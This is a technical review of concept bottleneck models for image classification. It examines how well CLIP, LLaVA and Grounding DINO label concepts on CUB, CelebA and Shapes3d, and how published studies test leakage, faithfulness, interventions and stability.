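If these are the usual macro averages, CLIP is only slightly better than guessing on the birds, and so is Grounding DINO on the celebrities. The Shapes3d figures must be calculated differently, because always answering "absent" would give a macro recall of 0.5. At least for CLIP, Debole and colleagues treated the Shapes3d concepts as multiple-choice questions, such as which of ten colours the floor is. They suspect that all three labellers do badly on Shapes3d because its artificial scenes look unlike the images the labellers were trained on.

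### Why the detector agrees so well on birds

Grounding DINO agrees almost perfectly with the human labels on CUB but does poorly on the other two datasets. In VLG-CBM, Srivastava and colleagues query the detector only for the concepts of the image's own class, which may explain much of the agreement on CUB. If Debole and colleagues kept that procedure and took each species' list from CUB's attributes, the detector could hardly report a wrong concept, because CUB's voted labels apply to whole species. Any listed concept it detected would count as correct, and every concept left out of the query would correctly count as absent.

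A rough calculation comes close to the published average recall of 0.90 and precision of 0.97. Suppose 20 of 100 attributes apply to a species, and the detector is asked only about those 20 and finds 16. The other 80 are marked absent because of the species label. Recall is then 0.80 for "present" and 1 for "absent", an average of 0.90. Precision is 1 for "present" and 80/84 for "absent", an average of 0.98. Such high agreement is therefore possible even if the detector misses a fifth of the features and all the correct "absent" answers come from the species label, though this doesn't prove that the labels were made this way.

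LLaVA had similar help, because Debole and colleagues began every question by telling it the class of the image. A model told that a picture shows a yellow-bellied flycatcher can answer a question about the belly without using the picture. That answer would also match the voted labels, which are the same whether or not the belly is in view. Comparing the labellers' answers with CUB's original per-image labels would be a stricter test, although those labels are noisier.

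### What the trained models learn

Debole and colleagues then trained a bottleneck with each kind of label and measured five things:

- Class F1 combines precision and recall for the class predictions, and 1 is perfect.
- Concept AUC measures how well each unit's scores rank images that show its concept above images that don't.
- Leakage measures how much better the model's concept scores predict the class than the human labels do.
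- Disentanglement is 1 if each unit helps predict only one human concept and 0 if it helps predict all of them equally.
- Impurity measures how far the links between units and human concepts differ from the links among the human concepts themselves. It is 0 if they match.

For leakage, Debole and colleagues sort the concepts from least to most correlated with the class. They train one linear classifier on the human labels for the first ℓ concepts and another on the model's scores for the same concepts, then record the difference in F1. The measure is

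LEAK = Σ max(gap_ℓ, 0) / (k · Z),

where k is the number of concepts and Z scales the maximum to 1. Concepts that say little about the class should predict it badly, so a large gap early in the list is suspicious. On simulated data, random concepts scored 0.02 and noisy copies of the class label up to 0.96.

In the table, "Human" is an ordinary concept bottleneck model trained on the human labels, and "LLaVA" is the same kind of model trained on LLaVA's answers.

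| Dataset | Model | Class F1 | Concept AUC | Leakage | Disentanglement | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | Human | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| | LLaVA | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| | LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| CelebA | Human | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
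| | LLaVA | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| | LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| CUB | Human | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| | LLaVA | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| | LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

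A model can classify well even when its concept scores are poor. On the bird images, Label-free CBM nearly matches the human-labelled model's class F1 (0.68 against 0.69), but its concept AUC is only 0.25, against 0.91 for the human-labelled model. On the celebrity images, VLG-CBM predicts gender better than the human-labelled model but has the worst concept scores of the five models.

The trained models also match human labels only about as well as the models that labelled their training data, or worse. CLIP's own scores have a concept AUC of 0.30 on Shapes3d, 0.38 on CelebA and 0.25 on CUB. The two methods that rely on CLIP stay within 0.03 of those values, so training a concept layer on CLIP's scores did almost nothing to correct them. VLG-CBM scores 0.79 on CUB, well below the 0.98 of its labeller, Grounding DINO.

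On CelebA, leakage is highest, at 0.99, in the model trained on LLaVA's answers. LLaVA received the person's gender, which is the class label, before the questions about makeup or neckties. VLG-CBM's class-based queries may also have raised leakage. Leakage is much lower in the two methods that use CLIP, which scores images without a class label.

The low leakage on CUB is weak evidence that a model's concept scores carry little extra information. Debole and colleagues warn that a model with poor class predictions will automatically show little leakage, and LaBo predicts classes poorly on CUB. The voted labels also nearly identify the species by themselves, so a model's scores can't predict it much better, however much extra information the scores carry.

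### Concept AUC below 0.5

Debole and colleagues define concept AUC as the area under the ROC curve, averaged over the concepts. For one concept, this area is the chance that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. If three photographs showing yellow bellies score 0.30, 0.28 and 0.21, and two photographs without them score 0.25 and 0.20, five of the six pairs are in the right order and the area is 0.83.

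By this definition, an area of 0.25 would mean that birds with a feature usually score lower for it than birds without it, and reversing every score would raise the area to 0.75. Scores that were merely noisy or uninformative could not produce a value that low. Moving a cutoff cannot change the area, which depends only on the order of the scores, yet the appendix attributes CLIP's low values on CUB to the weights and cutoffs that turn scores into answers.

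The numbers look more like the area under the precision–recall curve, for which guessing scores the share of images that show the concept. Every Shapes3d image has exactly 5 of the 42 concepts (three colours, a size and a shape), so guessing would average 0.12, and the lowest value in the table for that dataset is 0.17. For yes-or-no answers the ROC area equals macro recall, but LLaVA's macro recall on CUB is 0.66 and its reported AUC is 0.74, which also suggests that the values are not ROC areas. Debole and colleagues' values can therefore rank the models within one dataset, but 0.25 should not be read as worse than guessing. *Text2Concept* (2023), which also scores concepts by their similarity to text in CLIP's space, reports an ROC area of 0.8 on RIVAL10, a dataset of animals and vehicles.

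### Orange birds and a chimpanzee with hooves

Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*, looked at which concepts CLIP gets wrong. They used CUB with all 312 attributes, RIVAL with 18, and Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), which has 85.

| Dataset | Class accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CUB | 75.84% | 24.43% |
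| RIVAL | 95.63% | 58.85% |
| AwA2 | 90.14% | 49.02% |

A bird typically has only a small fraction of the 312 attributes, so answering "no" to all of them would be correct far more than 24% of the time. The concept accuracy here therefore can't be the share of correct yes-or-no answers after applying a sensible cutoff to the scores. The figures are useful mainly for comparing models that Selvaraj and colleagues measured in the same way.

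CLIP tends to assign a bird's main colour to every part of its body. For one orange and black bird, the five highest-scoring concepts were an orange bill, upper tail, throat, breast and forehead. For a yellow bird, the top four were a yellow throat, upper tail, bill and under tail.

The animal scores hardly distinguish between concepts. For a photograph of a chimpanzee, the highest-scoring concepts included hooves, tusks and horns. Each of the top eight scored 0.012 or 0.013. These scores appear to be shares that add up to 1, in which case 85 equally strong concepts would get 0.0118 each. A ranked list of the top concepts would not show how close their scores are.

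### When the part is out of view

None of these comparisons separates a model that detects bellies from one that recognises a species and scores its usual features. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this by keeping the class fixed and varying whether the part was visible. For a part such as a tail, they compared CLIP's scores on three sets of images:

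1. images of a class that has the part, with the part visible
2. images of the same class with the part out of view
3. images of a class that never has the part

They repeated this with ten random samples for each combination of classes and part. The failure rate is how often the second set had a higher average score than the first. They used CUB, ImageNet with added part labels, and MonumAI, a dataset of architectural styles with parts such as arches and columns.

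| Dataset | Part visible | Same class, part out of view | Other class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

On the bird images, changing the class lowers the average score by almost three points, while hiding the part doesn't lower it at all. Chance alone would give a failure rate of 50%. On ImageNet, changing the class lowers the score by more than four points, while hiding the part lowers it by 0.17.

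Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge that photographs in which a part is out of view are more often close-ups, which tend to raise CLIP's scores. This could hide a real response to the part, so the experiment may make CLIP look somewhat worse than it is. A cleaner version would cover or erase the part in the same photograph.

### Where the errors come from

The experiment above is the best evidence that concept scores disagree with human labels partly because CLIP's score for a part depends largely on the class it recognises. A goldfinch photographed from behind gets a high score for "yellow belly" because CLIP associates goldfinches with yellow bellies.

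A second cause is that CLIP links attributes only weakly to objects. It detects that something is yellow and that there is a belly, but often not that the belly is yellow. The all-orange bird fits this explanation. Shapes3d is a cleaner case because its colours vary independently. Debole and colleagues found that, in both models that used CLIP's scores on this dataset, the unit for "green object" also carried information about green floors and walls, as well as lime ones.

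CLIP's weakness at binding attributes to objects could account for much of its poor result on that dataset, even if it recognised what the images showed. A labeller that identified all three colours in a scene but couldn't tell which belonged to the floor, wall or object would place each colour correctly about a third of the time. That is close to CLIP's precision of 0.32 and recall of 0.30, but those figures also include size and shape, so the match may be partly coincidence.

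A likely reason for both problems is that CLIP's training only rewards matching images and captions within a batch. Captions usually name the bird and rarely list its parts, and the few that mention a yellow belly mostly accompany pictures of birds that have one. A batch is also unlikely to contain two captions that differ only in which part is yellow, so "yellow" and "bird" are normally enough to find the match. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because these studies tested the trained model and did not vary its training captions.

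A concept layer can add its own errors. Zhong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that the usual cross-entropy loss treats every concept separately, so it doesn't account for the fact that a plain yellow belly can't also be red. They train with a loss that compares concepts with one another. They also give each concept its own learned query, which collects the relevant visual information from the image, instead of relying on one vector for the whole image.

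### Keeping the parts of CLIP that look at the object

Kazmierczak and colleagues also tried to remove the influence of context without retraining CLIP. In the vision transformers they studied, the image vector is approximately a sum of contributions from each attention head at each patch of the image. The similarity to a phrase is therefore a sum too, and each head has a map of where its share comes from. Their method, CHILI, works as follows:

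1. Smooth each head's map to remove isolated spikes, which tend to carry information about the whole image.
2. Compare the map with human outlines of the concept, using the area they share divided by the area they cover together (IoU).
3. Give the head the weight w = 1 − exp(−α · IoU), averaged over many images, where α is a setting.
4. Multiply each head's map by its weight and add up the results to get the new concept score.

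With α = 5, a head whose map overlaps the outline by 0.4 gets a weight of 0.86, and one with an overlap of 0.05 gets 0.22.

The improvement was small. Kazmierczak and colleagues used ROC area, where guessing gives 0.5, to measure how well the scores separated images where the part is visible from images of the same class where it isn't. The area rose from 0.495 to 0.596 on ImageNet, from 0.550 to 0.587 on MonumAI and from 0.485 to 0.533 on the birds. Class accuracy fell by less than a point on all three. The method also needs human outlines of the concepts, which take more work to produce than yes-or-no labels.

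### Adding a few human labels

Correcting CLIP with human labels works much better. Selvaraj and colleagues add a learned correction to its scores:

C = E(x) · T + LN(p) · W.

Here E(x) is CLIP's image vector, T holds the concepts' text vectors, and their product is the usual similarity. The correction uses p, the average of the encoder's patch features, rescaled by LN, and a learned matrix W. Training combines three losses. One penalises wrong classes, and another penalises differences from the human labels on the few images that have them. The third spreads the benefit to unlabelled images by making two photographs of the same class have similar concept scores:

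−log [ exp(sim(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(Cᵢ, Cₘ)/τ) ],

where i and j are the pair, m runs over all the other images in the batch including j, and τ is a setting. Suppose τ is 0.1 and photograph i has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and 0.7 to one photograph of another class. The fraction is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If both similarities were 0.9, the loss would be 0.69.

| Dataset | Labelled images per class | Concept accuracy before | After | Class accuracy before | After |
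|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 9 | 24.43% | 63.53% | 75.84% | 81.45% |
| RIVAL | 8 | 58.85% | 77.48% | 95.63% | 98.47% |
| AwA2 | 10 | 49.02% | 81.13% | 90.14% | 93.20% |

After training, the top concepts for the orange and black bird included an orange lower body, a black wing and a black nape. On microscope images of white blood cells, accuracy on 31 expert-defined attributes rose from 42.56% to 64.19% with half of the available labels and a version of CLIP trained for pathology.

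"A few labels" means 0.1% of the available labels for RIVAL, 1.4% for AwA2 and 30% for the bird dataset, CUB. The share is higher for CUB because it has only about 30 training photographs per species. Each labelled photograph has 312 attributes, so 30% comes to more than 500,000 judgements.

The third loss also relies on all photographs of a class showing the same concepts. It pushes the "yellow belly" score of a goldfinch seen from behind towards that of one seen from the front, which is the error that Kazmierczak and colleagues found in CLIP. Selvaraj and colleagues measured the spread of concept scores within a species, which fell from 0.19 to 0.08. Some of the gain on CUB may therefore come from learning each species' typical attributes.

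Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, need fewer labels and don't require images of a class to agree. Their model, VH-CBM, ignores the similarity between image and text. People label a small set of images, and a Gaussian process for each concept estimates the answer for every other image from the labelled ones near it in the vision-language model's space. The influence of a labelled image with vector z′ on a new image with vector z depends on

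K(z, z′) = α² exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ρ²),

where α and ρ are fitted to the data. With α = 1, a labelled image at a distance of ρ has an influence of 0.61, and one three times as far away has 0.01. An image far from every labelled example gets an uncertain estimate, which tells the researchers which concepts to have people label next.

Even with human labels on just 1% of the images, VH-CBM predicted concepts more accurately than bottlenecks that rely only on a vision-language model. Its probabilities were also better calibrated, meaning that concepts given a 70% chance were present closer to 70% of the time. Its concept predictions kept improving with more labels.

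Both methods leave the image encoder frozen, so the information they recover must already have been in its features. Much of the error in CLIP's concept scores therefore comes from comparing the image vector with the text vector for a phrase. A few hundred labelled images may help someone building a label-free model more than a longer concept list or a better final layer would.

### Newer models

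These results are weak evidence about the best multimodal models of 2026. Debole and colleagues tested a small LLaVA model. They expected larger models such as Llama 3.2 Vision to label better, but left them out because they require more computing power. Even the small model labelled celebrities and birds better than CLIP did, although it had the advantage of being given the class. *Concepts Worth Having* repeated its experiments with DINOv3, an image model from 2025, and again found that a few human labels gave more accurate concepts than a vision-language model's labels alone.

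Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) argue in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that the field has no standard way to check whether a concept is present in an image or where it appears, and they propose a measure for each. A fair test of a current model would check every concept without naming the class, and would include photographs in which the part being checked is hidden.

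## Testing whether the finished model's explanations are faithful

Researchers can find wrong concept scores by comparing them with human labels, but this doesn't show how the rest of the model uses the scores. To test that, they change one part of the finished model, such as the final layer, a concept score or the concept list, and see how the prediction or explanation changes.

### Replacing the final layer with the true rule

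If a unit named "red" actually responds to circles, a trained final layer will learn to treat the unit's score as evidence for circles, and the model will still classify correctly. Schmalwasser and colleagues prevented this by replacing the learned final layer with the true rule that links concepts to classes. They used Elements, a synthetic dataset in which each image shows one object with a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square. The dataset has 36 classes, so guessing would be right about 3% of the time.

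| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, learned final layer | Class accuracy, true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Label-free CBM with CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Label-free CBM with DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| VLG-CBM with Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Accuracy with the learned final layers did not reveal the problem. VLG-CBM classified perfectly with its own final layer, but hardly better than chance with the true rule in its place.

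VLG-CBM's concept accuracy of 85% is compatible with this failure because most concepts are absent from any one image. Suppose the 36 classes combine four shapes, three colours and three textures. Each image shows three of the ten concepts, and 85% accuracy means an average of 1.5 mistakes per image. If every mistake is a missed concept, the model misses half of the concepts that are present, on average, and correctly marks the other seven as absent. The rule combines shape, colour and texture, so one miss can give the wrong class. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that Grounding DINO, which supplied the labels, was poor at detecting concepts that were present.

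If missed concepts were the only problem, the result would probably be above 4%, since the rule could still get the missing part right by chance. Mismatched scales may explain the rest. If the "blue" unit always scores higher than the "red" one, a rule that picks the highest-scoring colour will never pick red, whereas a learned final layer can correct for the difference. A low result can therefore come from badly scaled scores as well as from units that detect the wrong thing. Label-free CBM seems to have had the opposite problem, since its units often ranked the right colour first even though many scores fell on the wrong side of the yes-or-no cutoff.

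The 4% figure is weak evidence of how VLG-CBM would do on photographs. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute the detector's trouble to the images, which show geometric shapes on white backgrounds, whereas the detector was trained on natural photographs. There is also no exact rule that defines bird species by plumage attributes. The nearest substitute for such a rule is a final layer trained on human concept labels, as in Koh and colleagues' independent version.

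More realistic datasets with a known rule would help. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) provides two generators for such data. One draws robots that differ in nine body parts and lets the researcher choose the rule. The other draws Sudoku boards with handwritten digits and has 27 concepts, one for the validity of each row, column and block. A board is valid only if all 27 are. If each concept score is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, applying the true rule to the scores accepts only 0.98²⁷, or 58%, of the valid boards. Decisions can therefore be poor even when concept accuracy is high and there is no scaling problem.

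A model can also pass the fixed-rule test and still have a final layer that uses leaked information, because the test evaluates only the concept scores, not the final layer that users will get. When Schmalwasser and colleagues trained the concept layer on true labels, its scores were perfect, but the learned final layer still scored 0.56 on a leakage measure that is zero by definition for the true rule.

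### Why random label errors cancel and systematic ones do not

Label-free models learn from surrogate labels, many of which are wrong. The effect of these errors depends on whether they follow a pattern that the backbone's features can express.

Take one concept unit with predicted value ĉ(x) for image x. Let f_j(x) be the backbone's j-th feature, c̃(x) the surrogate label and c*(x) the true one. With squared error or cross-entropy, the gradient for the unit's j-th weight is proportional to the average of (ĉ − label) · f_j over the images. Training on surrogate labels stops when this average is zero for every feature:

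average of (ĉ − c̃) f_j = 0.

To see whether the same weights also suit the true labels, replace c̃ with c* and split the difference:

average of (ĉ − c*) f_j = average of (ĉ − c̃) f_j + average of (c̃ − c*) f_j.

The first term on the right is zero, which leaves the average product of the label error and the feature. If this average is zero for every feature, training on the wrong labels gives the same unit as training on the right ones.

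Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of a labeller that reports a boat in any image that contains water. In this invented version, the backbone has one feature for boats and one for water, and the labels are 1 for "boat" and −1 for "no boat".

| Photograph | Boat feature | Water feature | True label | Patternless error | Error from labelling water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat on a lake | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
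| Boat in a yard | 1 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Empty lake | −1 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Empty yard | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Average of error × boat feature** | | | | **0** | **−1** |
| **Average of error × water feature** | | | | **0** | **1** |

The true labels give the unit a weight of 1 on the boat feature and 0 on the water feature. The patternless errors leave these weights unchanged. The water errors change them to 0 and 1, so the unit named "boat" detects water instead. Random errors would rarely cancel out this well with only four photographs, but they nearly do over thousands.

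Randomly flipped yes-or-no labels behave slightly differently. Their average error is not zero, because a flip always moves a label away from the truth. If a quarter of the labels flip, images with the concept have the label "yes" 75% of the time and images without it 25% of the time. This squeezes the scores together without changing their order, so the unit still detects the right concept.

Schmalwasser and colleagues confirmed this on Elements by adding 25% random noise to the true labels. A concept layer trained on these noisy labels was 98% accurate, and applying the true rule to its predictions classified 98% of images correctly. With the same rule and training images, Label-free CBM using CLIP's labels classified only 54% correctly.

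One test of a real labeller is to correlate its errors with each backbone feature. Errors from CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO correlated significantly with many features, on Elements and on the 50 CUB attributes examined. Randomly flipping 40% of the CUB labels produced only about as many significant correlations as expected by chance.

The size of the correlation is a poor guide to which labeller is best. It averaged 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, and Schmalwasser and colleagues prefer Grounding DINO on this measure because its average was lowest. But the fixed-rule test ranked the models in nearly the opposite order, with 4% for Grounding DINO and 78% for DINOv3. Correlation ignores how large the errors are. The models also used different training losses, and the derivation doesn't strictly cover Label-free CBM's cos cubed loss.

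This test needs true concept labels. If the test used CUB's voted labels, a labeller that assumes every goldfinch photograph shows a yellow belly would appear to make no errors.

### Concepts learned from another dataset

Yuksekgonul and colleagues' post-hoc method can learn "striped" from a separate annotated collection, whose labels may all be right but whose images look different from those being classified. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained concept layers on four kinds of images and applied each layer to single Elements objects. The learned final layer scored 100% every time.

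| Images used to learn the concepts | Concept accuracy on those images | Concept accuracy on single objects | Class accuracy, true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single objects | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 100% | 70% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 82% | 89% | 85% |
| Abstract patterns | 98% | 77% | 21% |

The layer trained on abstract patterns performs very well on images of that kind but fails on the images of interest. The second row seems to show another scaling problem, in which the scores are in the right order but on the wrong side of the cutoff.

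A simple check can flag this risk without concept labels for the new images. Train a linear classifier to tell from the backbone's features which dataset an image comes from, and measure its error rate e on held-out images. The estimated divergence between the datasets is

d = 2(1 − 2e).

If the classifier can only guess, its error rate e is 0.5 and the divergence d is 0. If it is wrong 10% of the time, d is 1.6. A theorem from domain adaptation research bounds the concept error on the new images by the error on the old ones plus d/2, plus two terms that Schmalwasser and colleagues treat as constant or negligible. When d is 1.6, d/2 adds 0.8 to the bound. The error cannot exceed 1 anyway, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. The divergence is more useful for comparing possible sources of concept images. Its correlation with the actual loss of concept accuracy was above 0.9 on Elements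 and above 0.85 for CUB and the annotated collection Broden, though two datasets offer few pairings to compare.

A high divergence is a warning sign but doesn't prove failure, because the classifier may have responded to something irrelevant to the concept, such as the background. A low divergence isn't reassuring if the concept labels were wrong.

### Removing concepts

If an explanation names the concepts behind a decision, deleting those concepts should change the prediction more than deleting others. Shi and colleagues tested this in their multimodal bottleneck, in which up to five concepts contribute to each class total. They deleted either the three concepts with the largest contributions or three chosen at random from those that had also counted in favour of the prediction, and compared the effects.

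| Class accuracy | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 81.7% | 76.5% |
| Only the top three concepts kept | 79.2% | 72.6% |
| Only three random concepts kept | 54.9% | 57.2% |
| Top three concepts removed | 12.9% | 7.6% |
| Three random concepts removed | 47.8% | 27.2% |

Removing the largest contributions shows that the listed concepts drive the predictions, but it doesn't test whether their names are accurate. A bottleneck made of random strings could do equally well, because removing its largest contributions would also change the totals most. The test is most useful for models with a residual path or a long list of small contributions, where the top few concepts may account for little of the decision.

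Sammani and colleagues choose which concepts to remove by meaning instead of by size. For a model that separates waterbirds from land birds, they set every bird-related concept to zero and report the expected drop in accuracy. This is a better test of whether the concept names are correct, although removing a mislabelled unit that identifies the class would also lower accuracy.

Deleting a concept's region from the image tests whether the concept's unit relies on that region. Saralajew and colleagues cite a study in which the concept scores of label-free bottlenecks kept 87% to 90% of their value after the deletion. If the scores are raw CLIP similarities, it is hard to tell from this ratio whether the units ignore the region. In the earlier goldfinch example, the photograph's similarity to "yellow belly" was 0.28 and the average was 0.22, so a score that fell all the way to the average would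 still keep 79% of its value. Comparing the fall with the normal spread of scores would be more informative.

Saralajew and colleagues also covered body parts in CUB photographs and found that the scores of concept embedding models, a type of bottleneck trained on human labels, barely changed. They then built a model that computes each concept score from one small patch of the image, so that the source of the score can be identified. When they trained it on voted labels, it used the bird's head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. Limiting each score to a small patch therefore doesn't ensure that the patch shows the named part.

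### Correcting concepts

One of the original reasons for having a bottleneck was to let users correct the model's concepts. In a standard model trained on human labels, these corrections can work well if the user chooses the right concepts. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) reports that correcting the 12 concepts the model was least sure about halved the error on CUB, while correcting concepts in random order took 43 corrections.

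A CLIP similarity is harder to correct than a probability, because no particular value means "present". A model trained on yes-or-no labels gives a probability, which the user can replace with 1 or 0. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* defines the general procedure, in which a function s turns a raw score into a probability, and the user picks the desired probability v and sets the score to s⁻¹(v). With the usual sigmoid function, a probability of 0.9 corresponds to a raw score of about 2.2. CLIP similarities come with no such function, so the user can't set scores this way or use probabilities to see which concepts the model is least sure about.

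The choice of number can decide the outcome. In the earlier photograph of a cardinal among yellow leaves, suppose a user sees the red feathers and wants to mark them as clearly present:

| New score for "red feathers" | Goldfinch total | Cardinal total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (unchanged) | 2.3 | −0.6 | Goldfinch |
| 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.4 | Goldfinch |
| 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 | Cardinal |

Both 2.0 and 3.0 are reasonable values for a bird with red feathers. Deleting a concept is similarly ambiguous, because a standardised score of zero is only the training average.

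The final layer was also trained on the model's own concept scores, including the wrong ones. Saralajew and colleagues point out that if high "yellow belly" scores came mostly from goldfinch images during training, the final layer will treat a corrected score as evidence about the species, not just the belly. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) makes the related argument that a unit can predict its concept well and still carry other information, which a correction would overwrite.

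Shi and colleagues' results show how much the method of correction matters. They used a detector's labels to edit all the concept scores of each image in one of three ways:

| Edit | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 76.5% |
| Replace all scores with yes-or-no labels | 49.4% | 58.6% |
| Add a small amount to each concept labelled "yes" | 87.1% | 83.2% |
| Add four times that amount | 77.3% | 71.7% |

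On ImageNet, replacing the concept scores with a detector's yes-or-no labels corrected 46% of the wrong predictions but made 50% of the right ones wrong. Shi and colleagues argue that this result doesn't make the concepts meaningless, because the labels discard the strength of each score and the detector misses many concepts.

The gains from small additions are also weaker evidence than they seem. During training, Shi and colleagues used the detector to check only for concepts listed for each image's class. If they labelled the test images in the same way, each positive label also gave the model information about the correct class. As a control, they shuffled which concept each label belonged to, and accuracy fell to 81.1% on ImageNet and 53.5% on CUB. Shuffling removes both the class information and the labels' meaning, so this control cannot separate their effects.

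Other published corrections rely more openly on knowing the correct class. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) classifies an image from a written caption. Adding the correct class's top concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 points on the classes the model most often got wrong. *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) shifts a misclassified image's scores by the average difference between right and wrong predictions for its true class. These edits show that the final layer responds to its inputs, but not that a user who can see the picture but doesn't know the class could correct the model.

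The test is more informative if it also sets concepts to deliberately wrong values. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) uses both correct and incorrect values, on the expectation that a model that relies on its concepts will improve with correct values and get worse with incorrect ones. A model that bypasses its concepts should respond less to either. A weak response can also occur because the chosen concepts carry little information about the class.

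### Stability

An explanation that changes when someone replaces "large" with "big" in the concept list is hard to trust, even if the prediction stays the same. Lai, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Vision-Language Interpretation via Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested Label-free CBM in three ways. They had GPT-3 replace 5% or 10% of the words in the concept list with synonyms, added slight noise to the text vectors, and added slight noise to the image pixels. They measured the change in the concept vector as

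‖c₁ − c₂‖ / ‖c₁‖,

where c₁ is the vector before the change and c₂ the one after it. They used the same formula for the class outputs.

On CUB, replacing 10% of the words changed Label-free CBM's concept vector by 23% and its class outputs by 34%. Accuracy fell only from 74.23% to 73.97%, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed this instability.

Lai and colleagues' remedy, the Faithful Vision-Language Concept model, retrains the concept layer to meet four conditions:

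- Its top concepts overlap with those of the original model.
- Those top concepts stay mostly the same when noise changes the scores.
- Its predictions stay close to the original model's.
- Its predictions also stay stable under noise.

The overlap is the share of the top k concepts that two explanations have in common, so two top-five lists with four shared concepts score 0.8. During training, the method searches for the small disturbances that do the most damage and adjusts the weights to resist them. After this training, replacing 10% of the words changed the concept vector on CUB by 1.2% and the outputs by 0.15%, and accuracy was 73.92%. Across all datasets and disturbances, the changes were about 90% smaller than before.

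A trustworthy explanation must be stable, but a model can easily be stable without being faithful, for example by giving every photograph the same explanation. Lai and colleagues' first condition prevents this by requiring the new explanations to resemble the old ones, but it also preserves the old ones' mistakes. A unit that consistently scores goldfinches high on "yellow belly" will still pass, whether or not the belly is visible.

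*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, a later paper, measures stability differently, using Jaccard similarity to compare the concepts active in a clean image with those active in a corrupted copy. Its method, which represents concepts in a curved space, raised this similarity by an average of 0.3 over its baseline.

A bottleneck does not necessarily make predictions more stable. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to vary pictures of birds and compared a post-hoc bottleneck with an ordinary classifier. The bottleneck changed its prediction more often at every strength of disturbance they tested, but after correction for multiple tests, the difference was significant only when they switched five of the generator's 15 concepts. On the RIVAL-10 dataset, both models were almost perfectly stable.

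### Training against leakage

f-CBM, by Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, tries to prevent leakage during training instead of only measuring it afterwards. An extra loss builds on the earlier definition of task leakage, comparing what each concept's predicted score ĉ and label c reveal about the class y:

[ (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y) ]²,

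where I is mutual information and H(y) is the uncertainty about the class before seeing any concept. With four equally common classes, H(y) is 1.39. If a score carries 0.6 units of information about the class and its label only 0.3, the fraction is 0.22 and the loss is 0.05. The square also penalises scores that carry less information than the label.

f-CBM also replaces the final layer's fixed weights with learned curves, one for each concept and class. A curve can level off, so that a very high score counts no more than a fairly high one. Moreau and colleagues reason that a more flexible final layer puts less pressure on the concept scores to carry extra information.

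The f-CBM tests used four categories of news articles with photographs, and 15 CUB species. Leakage in the table is the fraction inside the square brackets, with negative values set to zero. "Independent" means the final layer was trained on the concept labels.

| Model, CLIP-base | News accuracy | News leakage | CUB accuracy | CUB leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without a bottleneck | 98.5% | – | 91.3% | – |
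| Label-free CBM | 98.1% | 0.388 | 69.8% | 0.063 |
| Independent | 97.3% | 0.027 | 66.2% | 0.032 |
| f-CBM | 97.7% | 0.005 | 79.3% | 0.026 |

On the news data, the leakage loss alone reduced leakage by 73% and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. With a larger CLIP model, f-CBM was still the most accurate bottleneck on CUB (85.3%), but the independent model leaked less (0.025, compared with 0.045 for f-CBM).

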